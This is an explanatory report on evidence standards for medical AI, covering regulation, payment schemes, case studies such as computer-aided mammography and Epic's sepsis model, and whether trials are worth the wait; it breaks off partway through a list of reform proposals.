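The EU's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other regulated products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The later date covers medical technologies, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026).

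Makers of medical devices will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, but the overlap may shrink. The European Commission can now limit the AI Act where device law already contains similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. In December 2025 it had proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. The delay makes little difference to trial evidence because the AI Act doesn't require clinical trials.

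Britain kept a version of older EU device law after it left the EU. Under those rules, companies have been able to place some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has been preparing to move more software into higher classes. Britain and the EU both require a clinical evaluation, but neither requires a new trial for most software.

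| Route | Does the company have to run a clinical trial? |
| --- | --- |
| US, software outside the device definition | No |
| US, 510(k) | Usually not |
| US, De Novo | Not always, but the FDA may expect a clinical study |
| US, premarket approval | Usually a clinical study, not necessarily randomised |
| EU, Class IIa and IIb | Usually not, if other clinical data are sufficient |
| EU, Class III | Usually a clinical investigation, not necessarily randomised |
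| EU AI Act | No |
| Britain, most software | Usually not |

Regulators in the US and Europe mainly check whether a device does what its maker claims at an acceptable risk. Neither system is designed to find out whether the device is better than usual care. If a maker claims that its software finds nodules on a scan, for example, an accuracy study is enough to test that claim.

### How Medicare pays

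Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, seldom pays for AI separately. It pays hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment, and the hospital has to cover the cost of any AI it uses from that amount. This favours software that shortens stays or saves staff time over software that keeps patients healthier a year later.

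Medicare can pay hospitals a temporary supplement for a new and costly technology. In 2020 it approved up to $1,040 per patient for software from Viz.ai that detects a possible blockage in a large artery of the brain and alerts a stroke specialist. The main argument for the supplement was that patients would get treatment sooner. Time to treatment is a process outcome, although shortening it could plausibly reduce disability.

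Applicants for the supplement normally had to show a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. In 2019 Medicare dropped this requirement for devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation, which the FDA can grant on early signs of promise. The devices still needed FDA authorisation.

Medicare pays separately for a small number of outpatient AI services, such as reading retinal photographs and estimating blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. Scribes and OpenEvidence don't need Medicare to decide to pay for them separately, which may be one reason they spread so fast.

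Medicare also has a policy called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for some treatments only if the patient takes part in an approved study. It has used this policy for replacement heart valves inserted through an artery, among other procedures, but rarely for software.

### The payment experiments of 2026

A Medicare programme called ACCESS, which began in July 2026, pays for technology-supported care of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Participating organisations receive their full payment only if enough patients reach set health targets. This ties payment to patients' health more closely than Medicare usually does for software.

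The FDA's Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot lets companies offer certain devices before they are authorised, while the agency learns from their use. The FDA (2026) announced the first manufacturer in the pilot on 22 July. By early September, the agency had admitted generative AI products from Cadence and Limbic, according to 康 (2026) in *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市*.

Together, the two programmes let a company earn money from an unauthorised product while it collects data on patients. Without a control group, the data may not show whether the product works. People tend to join a blood pressure programme when their readings are high, and many of those readings would have fallen anyway, just as depression eased among people on the waiting list in Therabot's trial. A company could therefore meet a health target even if its product does little.

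### Germany pays while the evidence comes in

German doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps since 2020, and the public insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, have to pay for them. An app must first be listed in a directory run by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices. A company that already has a comparative study showing a benefit can get a permanent listing. A company with only promising early data can get a provisional listing for 12 months if it submits a plan for such a study, and the institute can extend the listing by up to 12 more months. Insurers pay during this period, and the company largely sets its own price for the first year. The company and the insurers negotiate a new price if the study shows a benefit, and the app is removed from the directory if it doesn't.

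By the end of 2024, 68 apps had entered the directory. Only 12 had enough evidence to be listed permanently from the start, so the other 56 began provisionally. About ten apps had left, some because their studies failed to show a benefit and others because the company withdrew. About 85% were still listed, but this isn't a success rate because many were still in their provisional period.

The scheme shows that companies will run trials if their income depends on it. The rules accept other comparative designs, but almost every company has chosen a randomised trial. These are mostly small companies, and similar companies elsewhere say they can't afford one. Provisional payment helps cover the cost. In the earlier invented example of a startup facing a $6 million trial, $4 million of income during the trial would leave it $2 million to raise elsewhere.

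A company can meet a trial requirement with a weak trial. Many of the German trials compared an app with a waiting list or usual care, relied on questionnaires and lost a large share of participants before the end. A company can also qualify by showing that its app improves a process, such as how well patients follow their treatment, without showing that it improves health. Insurers bear much of the risk, since they don't recover the first year's payments if an app fails. Negotiated prices have averaged less than half of what companies first charged, which suggests that insurers paid generously when the evidence was weakest.

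The scheme is also a limited guide to AI. Most of the apps are structured courses for conditions such as depression, insomnia and back pain, and many use little or no machine learning. A randomised trial of such an app is fairly easy, because each patient uses it separately and can report symptoms within three months. A trial of a sepsis alert would need whole wards or hospitals and far more patients.

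### Conditional recommendations in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on what is worth using, has taken a similar approach since 2022. In an early value assessment, it can recommend a product for use while hospitals and companies collect specified evidence, and it reviews the recommendation later.

NICE has conditionally recommended some AI tools and asked for more research on others. In 2023 it conditionally recommended nine AI products that outline organs and tumours for radiotherapy planning. A specialist checks every outline before treatment, so an error is likely to be caught. That year it also said that software for spotting suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research before the NHS used it routinely. In early 2025 it conditionally recommended four products that help staff find broken bones on X-rays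 in urgent care.

NICE's condition puts less financial pressure on companies than Germany's. An early value assessment doesn't oblige the NHS to pay, so a company gains a respected endorsement but no guaranteed income to fund a study. NICE also doesn't require evidence from randomised trials. Data on missed fractures and repeat visits may be enough for fracture software, but similar data would not be enough for a tool meant to save lives.

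### What hospitals test

A hospital can set a higher standard than the regulator by running its own retrospective validation and silent trial before it switches a tool on. The American Hospital Association's survey for 2023 found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Federal figures for 2024 were higher, at roughly 80% for accuracy and 75% for bias, though the two sources may not have counted the same thing. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to test their models.

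These are hospitals' own reports, and "tested" could mean running a year-long silent trial or reviewing a spreadsheet from the vendor. Even a test done in good faith can be too small. Suppose a hospital checks a sepsis model on 200 patients with sepsis, 20 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. If the model flags 16 of the 20, its sensitivity for that group is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The hospital still can't tell whether the model misses about 6% of sepsis cases in that group or about 44%. Pooling results with other hospitals would help more than repeating the test in each one.

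### A calculation of money saved

Hospitals also want to know whether a tool will pay for itself. In August, Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026) published a method in *FLARE* for estimating this. They list every step of a patient's care and ask for the shortest, most likely and longest time each takes. They then multiply the average of the three times by the staff's cost per minute to get the cost of the step. They estimate the AI's cost in a similar way and compare the totals with and without it.

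Their example is software that detects a blocked large artery on a CT scan of the brain's blood vessels, for stroke patients in the Canadian province of Alberta. A radiologist and a neurologist take 5, 10 or 30 minutes to read the scan, or 15 on average. At 74 cents a minute each, the reading costs 22.20 Canadian dollars. Over the whole course of care, Idoko and colleagues estimate a saving of $54.65 per patient with AI. Building the software costs $29,827 and running it costs $188,338 a year, so the first year costs $218,166 after rounding. The number of patients needed to break even is

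218,166 ÷ 54.65 ≈ 3,992

From the second year, with the software already built, the hospital would need about 3,446 patients a year.

Idoko and colleagues describe a positive return at a typical volume of 5,000 patients a year, which is the number of strokes in all of Alberta. One hospital would have to treat 80% of the province's stroke patients to break even in the first year, so the example supports a shared provincial system much better than a purchase by a single hospital.

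The break-even point also depends heavily on the saving per patient. The published range of 3,871 to 4,114 patients comes from varying only the cost of the AI. Varying the cost of care between the paper's low and high estimates gives a much wider range.

| Case | Saving per patient | Patients to break even in year one | Return over five years at 5,000 patients a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | $25.10 | About 8,700 | −35% |
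| Expected | $54.65 | 3,992 | 41% |
| Optimistic | $97.50 | About 2,240 | 151% |

(Idoko and colleagues give about 44% for the expected case, but their yearly figures add up to 41%.)

The expected saving of $54.65 per patient looks doubtful. The AI changes only how staff interpret the scan of the blood vessels. In the paper's list of steps, that reading costs $22.20 and confirming the blockage costs $13.80, so even software that made both steps free would save only $36. At that saving, the break-even point would be about 6,060 patients, more than Alberta has.

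Idoko and colleagues also make an error in the other direction by pricing a radiologist at $44.61 an hour, the same as a CT technologist and about a third of what they allow for an emergency physician. At the emergency physician's rate, the two steps would cost about $105 and the possible saving would be much larger. They present the case as a demonstration, not a precise estimate, and haven't checked it against a hospital's real costs. A hospital could use the method with its own figures, but it shouldn't reuse the 3,992.

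More importantly, FLARE's stroke example estimates money saved under certain assumptions and doesn't measure health gained. If the software missed more blockages but doctors read scans just as quickly, the calculated return would be the same. The calculation also leaves out the software's main potential benefit, preventing disability through faster treatment. Suppose it spared one patient in 1,000 from needing care that costs $50,000 a year. With 5,000 patients, that would save $250,000 for each year of care avoided, nearly as much as the estimated saving in staff time. Only a study of patients can show whether the software prevents that much disability.

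Saving staff time may not save the hospital money either. A radiologist who finishes ten minutes early is paid the same, so the hospital gains only if it uses that time for something else.

### Do higher-level decisions face a lower bar?

*Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), a commentary from the London School of Economics, argues that the people who buy AI do not bear the consequences. It also makes the stronger claim that decision-makers at higher levels require less evidence before adopting AI. If so, a health minister would require less evidence than a hospital board, and the board less than ward staff.

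This is plausible, since senior officials often see a summary and a budget instead of the tool. But the commentary offers no data comparing decisions at different levels. Its examples instead concern doctors who found fewer polyps without AI after getting used to it, clinicians who relied too much on AI despite training, and scribes whose effects on patients nobody measures. It also cites a survey in which over 90% of executives reported no measurable effect of AI on productivity, but this doesn't show how much evidence they asked for before adopting it. The white paper behind the commentary, the World Economic Forum's *Meaningful Outcomes Determine the Winners of the Health AI Race* (2026), draws on expert interviews, which are a reasonable source of hypotheses but can't establish a general rule.

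In several of the cases above, national bodies asked for more evidence than hospitals or individual doctors needed. Germany's national institute requires a comparative study, while an individual American doctor can start using OpenEvidence with a licence number. NICE held back chest X-ray software that a hospital could legally have bought. The FDA is a partial exception, since it clears tools that some hospitals then test more thoroughly. The evidence that decision-makers ask for may depend more on what they have to pay and whether they can refuse than on how senior they are. A fair test would be to record what evidence each department, hospital and national body asked for before adopting the same product.

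## What does it cost to adopt too early, and what does it cost to wait?

Hospitals that adopt a tool before anyone has tested it in a trial may spend years paying for something that doesn't help, and they are often slow to give it up. If they wait for a trial and the tool works, patients go without it during the wait. Which mistake is worse depends mainly on how long the tool would stay in use and how quickly hospitals would drop it after a bad result.

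### Computer-aided mammography

The best-documented case of early adoption is computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998. The early evidence came mostly from laboratory studies, which measured how often the software marked cancers on selected images. In 2001 American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

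Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, all between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

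CAD didn't help radiologists find more cancers overall, and the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than about 15%. The last row suggests it may have made some radiologists miss cancers. Lehman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that radiologists more often overlook a visible cancer if the software fails to mark it. But those 107 radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their readings, so the few mammograms they read without it may have been unusual, and the study didn't randomly assign which mammograms were read with CAD. The study is much better evidence that CAD didn't help than that it did harm.

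False marks are a likely reason for the failure. Even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

A randomised trial did exist by 2008, but it did not test whether CAD helped a radiologist who would otherwise read alone, as was usual in American clinics. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists reading without it in Britain, and concluded that CAD could be an alternative to the second reader. The software could have saved work there even if it added nothing in American clinics, which usually had no second reader to replace.

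Lehman and colleagues put the American cost at more than $400 million a year. At that rate, the total from 2008 to 2018 would have been about $4 billion. If we generously assume that a trial would have cost $20 million, it would have paid for itself by ending the payments three weeks sooner.

Some women were probably harmed in other ways. American radiologists were reading roughly 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD, based on the paper's figures. If the software caused the difference in ductal carcinoma in situ, it led to about 6,000 extra diagnoses a year. Some of those women may have avoided an invasive cancer later, which one year of follow-up couldn't show, but others had treatment they didn't need. Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee also blame CAD for more false alarms, in a 2022 commentary that UCLA Health summarises. A 2008 meta-analysis supports them, although Lehman and colleagues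 found no increase.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. A large outside test followed three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays, and the patient developed sepsis in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients. That is about 6,900 stays, and only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

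Doctors and nurses recognise sepsis without software, so patients in the 67% of cases the software missed may still have been treated. The clearest harm is lost staff time. At five minutes each, the roughly 6,000 false alerts would take about 500 hours, and staff who see that many may stop reading the correct ones.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the sepsis model's first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model may have been useful at some hospitals and no better than guessing at others, and a hospital could find out which only by testing it.

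Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but argues that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when it began, which is what matters for an early warning.

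Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a different type of algorithm, is trained on each hospital's own records, and predicts sepsis as the 2016 guidelines define it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases.

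| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version performed better at every site and raised roughly half as many false alerts for each case it caught. The comparison may slightly overstate its advantage, because its alerts were live while the first version ran silently, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers then count as signs of sepsis. However, the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

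The 60% figure also leaves out patients who already had sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there. These misses matter less than others, since an early warning is of little use to someone who arrives with sepsis.

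Outside testing probably helped produce a more accurate version of the model, but it came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did better with either one, and the benefit to patients is still unknown.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are another sign of problems after launch. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 authorised AI devices and found that companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Under US law, companies can recall a device to correct it as well as to remove it, so they may fix faulty software with a patch.

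The 60 devices had 182 recalls between them, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices with 510(k) clearance. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices, so a device with ten recalls counts ten times. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of all the AI devices had a first recall within a year and 8.2% within five years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds compared with devices from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon.

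Neither link shows cause. The analysis adjusted for specialty and for whether the FDA had cleared the device before or after 2020, but not for how many hospitals used the device. Large listed companies sell scanners that hospitals use every day, so users are more likely to notice faults, and these companies employ staff to report them. A startup's product may have no recalls because it has hardly any users. If investor pressure were the main cause, startups that depend on venture capital might be expected to have many recalls too, but they have few.

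The link between recalls and missing validation has a similar problem, because companies probably report no clinical study most often for AI built into scanners, and a scanner can break in ways that software alone can't. Of the 182 recalls, 27 were for physical or biochemical hazards, which testing the algorithm probably wouldn't have prevented. But 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and testing on patients' data might have caught some of those. The type of testing made no visible difference. Recalled devices averaged 1.9 recalls each if the company had tested them on past data and 2.0 if it had run a prospective trial, compared with 3.4 if it had reported no validation.

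The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures. This does not refute them, because the researchers took them from the FDA's own public records.

Recalls also miss failures like CAD's. Companies recall devices that are faulty or break the rules. Software that marks mammograms exactly as its maker described gives no reason for a recall, even if it costs $400 million a year and finds no extra cancers.

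### What patients lose while hospitals wait

The harm from waiting is harder to see, because nobody records which patients a missing tool would have helped. The paper on sepsis definitions, for example, reports 1.7 million adult hospital admissions with sepsis a year in the United States, and a 4% rise in mortality with each hour's delay in treatment. If 10% of these patients die and a good alert would get treatment to one in ten of them an hour sooner, the alert would save about 680 lives a year, and a two-year wait would mean nearly 1,400 more deaths. This is an upper estimate because, as with TREWS, patients who are treated late might do worse anyway, and waiting would do no harm if the alert didn't speed up treatment.

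Patients lose more from waiting once a trial has shown a benefit. In *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, Topol argues that radiologists should now use AI for every mammogram, largely because of the MASAI trial. Elmore, who co-leads the PRISM trial, warned in a reply on Topol's newsletter that adoption without rigorous evaluation could repeat the mistakes of CAD. The evidence is much stronger than it was for CAD in 2002, so the comparison is a little harsh. But Elmore's caution makes sense in the United States. As with CAD, AI there would assist a single reader, while the best trial tested it in place of a second one. A long wait is harder to justify in Sweden, where the trial matches normal practice.

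The harm from waiting also depends on what care patients have without the tool. LSE points out that Indonesia has roughly 1,000 psychiatrists for nearly 300 million people. Therabot outperformed a waiting list, which is close to what most people with depression in Indonesia face. A chatbot that is merely better than no treatment could do a lot of good there, but it could leave patients worse off if it mishandles people at risk of suicide and no staff are monitoring it.

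Hospitals that wait may also get evidence about an old product, as happened with the Kenyan trial. Lehman and colleagues' 2015 study used mammograms from 2009 and earlier. Wong and colleagues published their results on Epic's second version more than three years after its release.

### When waiting for a trial pays

An invented example puts these costs together. A tool has an even chance of being good or bad. If it is good, it prevents 1 death a year per 1,000 patients. If it is bad, it causes 0.5 deaths, perhaps because staff trust it too much. A hospital that adopts it now and keeps it saves, on average,

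0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 lives a year

A two-year trial would show which kind of tool it is. The hospital would then adopt a good tool and reject a bad one, which saves

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 lives a year

Economists call the difference of 0.25 lives a year the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after a study instead of before it. But if the hospital waits, the tool saves nobody in the first two years. If the tool would stay in use for T years from today, the two choices save the same expected number of lives when 0.25 × T = 0.5 × (T − 2), or T = 4. Waiting is expected to save more lives only if the tool would stay in use for more than four years.

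The hospital could instead give the tool to a random half of its patients during the trial. That would save 0.125 lives a year for two years and reduce the break-even point to three years.

| Years in use, counted from today | Adopt now and keep it | Wait for the trial | Give it to a random half, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
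| 5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

(Expected lives saved in total, per 1,000 patients treated each year.)

In this case, giving the tool to a random half is always better than waiting, because the tool is expected to do more good than harm even before anyone knows which kind it is.

A trial's result is worth less if the product changes during the trial. Suppose the result has only a 50% chance of still applying to the version on sale, and that otherwise the hospital has to adopt that version on the original odds. The break-even point then rises from four years to six for a hospital that waits, and from three years to four for one that gives the tool to half its patients.

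The starting odds matter even more. If the tool had an 80% chance of being good, adopting it now would save 0.7 lives a year, and a trial would raise that only to 0.8. Waiting for the trial would then save more lives overall only after 16 years. If a bad tool did nothing instead of causing deaths, waiting would never save more lives than adopting now, though it could save a lot of money, as it would have with CAD.

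The example is too favorable to trials because it assumes they give a clear answer after two years. If 20 in every 1,000 patients die without the tool, a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall to 19. A single hospital could not recruit that many in two years, though a national health service or several large hospital groups could.

### If the hospital can't remove the tool

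So far, the hospital that adopts early keeps the tool whatever the trial finds. Suppose instead that another health system runs the trial, and the hospital drops the tool if the result is bad. If it could drop the tool immediately, adopting now would be the best choice. The hospital would save 0.25 lives a year during the trial and 0.5 a year afterwards, so it would save 0.5 more lives in total than a hospital that waited.

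The hospital loses 0.5 lives for each year it takes to remove a bad tool, or 0.25 on average, since the tool is bad only half the time. A two-year delay cancels the whole advantage of adopting early, so in this example adopting first makes sense only if the hospital can remove a bad tool within two years of finding out. If it can never remove the tool, waiting is better whenever the tool would stay in use for more than four years, as before. Adopting first also depends on some other hospitals waiting, because if every hospital adopts at once there is no comparison group.

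The two best-documented cases took longer than two years. Lehman and colleagues cite American studies going back to 2007 that found no improvement with computer-aided detection (CAD). Yet Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. Lehman told AuntMinnie that CAD was "a story of getting ahead of ourselves". In The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), the physician Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it. Medicare stopped in 2018, about 11 years after the first of those studies.

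Epic's customers have been slow too. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the critical outside test and nearly three years after Epic released a replacement. Some organisations may have found that the first version worked well on their own patients, since its accuracy varied so much.

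Money explains part of the delay with CAD. Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for it and many private insurers paid more than $20, so a clinic that switched it off would have lost income. Contracts can have a similar effect, because a hospital halfway through a five-year subscription saves nothing by turning the software off early unless the contract lets it cancel after a bad result.

Integration is often a bigger obstacle to removing an AI tool. A hospital that installs a sepsis alert may stop using its previous screening method, which it would have to rebuild if it removed the alert. The Wisconsin health system gave up most of its remote human scribes after its trial, so it would have to find many scribes again if the software disappointed. Doctors may also lose skills. If the fall in polyp detection among doctors used to AI is real, a hospital that withdraws the software could temporarily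 detect fewer polyps than it did before adopting it.

Standalone tools are easier to drop. A doctor can stop using OpenEvidence immediately, but hospitals that connect it to their record systems may find it harder to stop.

Dependence on a tool also makes it harder to evaluate. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal design would have run both versions of Epic's model silently. They couldn't do this, because the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

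## What standard of trial evidence does the boom justify?

The amount of money invested in a tool is a poor guide to how much it could help or hurt a patient, so investment alone can't determine the standard of evidence. Still, the boom supports spending much more on evidence, though not running a large trial of every product. Well-funded tools can reach millions of patients quickly, which makes a trial of each one more valuable, and the sector could afford many more trials than it runs.

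### What investment changes

A company that has raised $300 million to sell a hospital alert has a lot to lose from a bad result, but a founder with one product and $3 million in the bank may want a good result just as badly. Either may choose a weak comparison, measure an easy outcome or leave a disappointing study unpublished. Both can guard against this by registering the trial in advance and having independent researchers analyse the data and publish whatever they find. High stakes are therefore a reason to make trials independent more than to make them larger.

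Funding also helps a company spread its product before anyone has studied it, by paying for sales staff or letting the company give the product away. Rare errors matter more when a product is widely used. OpenEvidence says doctors consulted it during nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026. If a tool used that often caused one serious mistake per 100,000 encounters, it would cause about 270 a month, and few hospitals would see enough of them to notice a pattern. Wide use also lowers the cost of research per patient. A $14 million trial costs $1,400 per patient if the tool will affect 10,000 patients, and $1.40 if it will affect 10 million.

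Venture funding is only a rough guide to how widely a tool will be used. Epic put its sepsis model into hundreds of hospitals without a venture round, while some startups raise large sums and find few customers. A regulator or payer can ask how many patients a tool will affect and how hard it would be to remove, and the answers are a better basis for a rule than the size of the company's last funding round.

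### Could the industry pay?

US digital health startups raised $14.2 billion in 2025, and 1% of that is $142 million. Some pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care with few extra visits or tests, have cost far less. TASTE, a Swedish trial, tested whether doctors should suck out the clot before opening a blocked heart artery. ADAPTABLE compared two doses of aspirin in American heart patients. EDITH is the British trial of AI in breast screening.

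| Trial | Participants | Approximate cost or main grant | Trials that $142 million would fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TASTE | 7,244 | $300,000 | About 470 |
| ADAPTABLE | 15,076 | $14 million | 10 |
| EDITH | 660,000 (planned) | £11 million (about $14 million) | About 10 |

These trials are cheap because someone else pays for most of the work. A national registry already recorded every procedure in TASTE, and the NHS would be screening the women in EDITH anyway.

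The $142 million would come to about $145,000 for each of the roughly 980 separate AI devices on the FDA's list, less than half the cost of the TASTE trial. A startup that set aside 1% of the median 2025 deal would have $120,000. If someone pooled the money, it would pay for good trials of the most important tools, but not for a trial of every tool.

Nobody currently pools it. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Jain, Cheatham and colleagues blame regulation and business models that give too little incentive to evaluate AI in real use. They warn that AI may raise the cost of care without improving outcomes. Cheatham works for the venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners, so at least one investor shares the concern.

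### Should risk set the standard instead?

One objection is that evidence requirements should depend on the risk to patients, not on how much money a company has raised. The Tony Blair Institute's *The risk of standing still* calls for rules proportionate to risk, and adds that the greater harm may come from not adopting new technology. The objection is right about individual products. Oura raised $900 million in one deal to sell a ring that tracks sleep, while software that calculates insulin doses could kill someone even if its maker had raised only $2 million.

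But the total risk is the risk to each patient multiplied by the number of patients, which investment affects. A rule based only on danger would also miss waste. CAD for mammograms was not especially dangerous, yet it cost more than $400 million a year and found no extra cancers.

Waste matters most when the money is public, because a health service that buys a useless tool has less to spend on nurses and operations, while investors who back one lose their own money. GMJ News' *NHS £10bn AI Investment Lacks Robust Evidence Framework, BMJ Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that England is investing £10 billion and expects £41 billion in benefits. It also reports a warning from the BMJ that digital health systems face far weaker evidence standards than medicines. Although the headline refers to AI investment, the government promised the same sum for NHS technology in general in its 2025 spending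 review, so much of the money may go on things like electronic records.

The investment would pay for itself if about a quarter of the promised benefits appeared, but forecasts for this kind of software can be too high by a factor of four or more. Microsoft advertises that its scribe saves five minutes per encounter, while the most favourable reading of the UCLA trial was about 75 seconds. One per cent of £10 billion would pay for nine trials on the scale of EDITH, which seems a reasonable price for finding out which benefits are real.

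### Small companies and constant updates

A trial requirement could leave the market to companies like Microsoft and GE Healthcare, which can pay for trials out of ordinary revenue. The median startup funding round wouldn't cover the cost of the ADAPTABLE trial. This is a good reason not to make every company pay for its own large trial before it can earn anything. Germany avoids the problem by having insurers pay small companies while they run their studies. But weak rules don't necessarily help startups either. Without trials, a hospital may buy from the vendor it already uses, and a small company with a better product has no accepted way to prove that it's better.

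Leaving the testing to hospitals would favour the large and wealthy ones. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who did not believe that any American health system could properly validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

Software also changes faster than researchers can test it. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* draws lessons from 13 evaluations funded by a national AI award. Only two were randomised trials. The others were quasi-experimental, meaning they estimated an effect without random assignment, in this case by comparing results before and after a tool's launch. NHS England recommends that future programmes encourage such designs, partly because they allow rapid updates.

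That is a good argument against freezing the software during a trial, but a weak one against randomising. If a company updates its product in the fourth month, a before-and-after study has the same mixture of versions as a randomised trial would, and it also can't rule out other changes at the hospital as the cause of a difference in results. A randomised trial can let every site with the tool take the update on the same day, and so test the policy of using the current version. NHS England has a stronger case where only one or two hospitals have the tool, or where it is already in use everywhere, since there may be nothing left to randomise.

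### Four proposals for reform

In a commentary in *Nature Medicine* on 21 April 2026, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto asked whether AI is improving healthcare. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, they call for more randomised trials and other prospective studies, a focus on outcomes that matter to patients, monitoring after launch, and stronger reporting and regulatory standards. They also suggest that research funding may favour novelty and accuracy over clinical impact.

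In *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (2026), an emergency physician explains that one of the two researchers' main concerns is whether a study can show that an AI tool caused an improvement. ICT Health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) adds that Wiens does not want to slow innovation. In these accounts, the researchers set no minimum trial size and don't say which tools could do without a trial, so a hospital that agrees with them might still not know what evidence to ask a vendor for.

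Angus and colleagues are more doubtful about trials. They think randomised trials, as currently run, are impractical as the default, because each tool might need several to cover all its uses and settings. Measuring the outcomes can cost more than developing the tool did. To study whether a smartwatch could detect an irregular heartbeat, researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people. Angus and colleagues expect many tools to reach patients after little evaluation, and they focus mostly on what happens afterwards.

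They still want proof of benefit, though. They criticise existing plans for monitoring AI because these check safety and compliance but not whether patients do better. They want a national network of health systems, built with federal money, that could run quick comparisons, randomised where possible. Their precedent is a programme that spent $35 billion and got more than 97% of American health systems onto electronic records within a decade. The comparison is imperfect, because it is easier to check that a hospital has installed a record system than that it is producing reliable evidence. The report's many co-authors include employees of Epic, Google and Microsoft, which would benefit from light requirements before launch, as well as academics who have spent their careers running trials.

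Abulibdeh and colleagues make the most specific proposal, in three phases:

- Phase 0, before clearance: the company tests the tool on past records from a diverse group of patients and reports the results by demographic group.
- Phase 1, around the time of clearance: a prospective study of at least 500 people in real clinics measures safety and usability.
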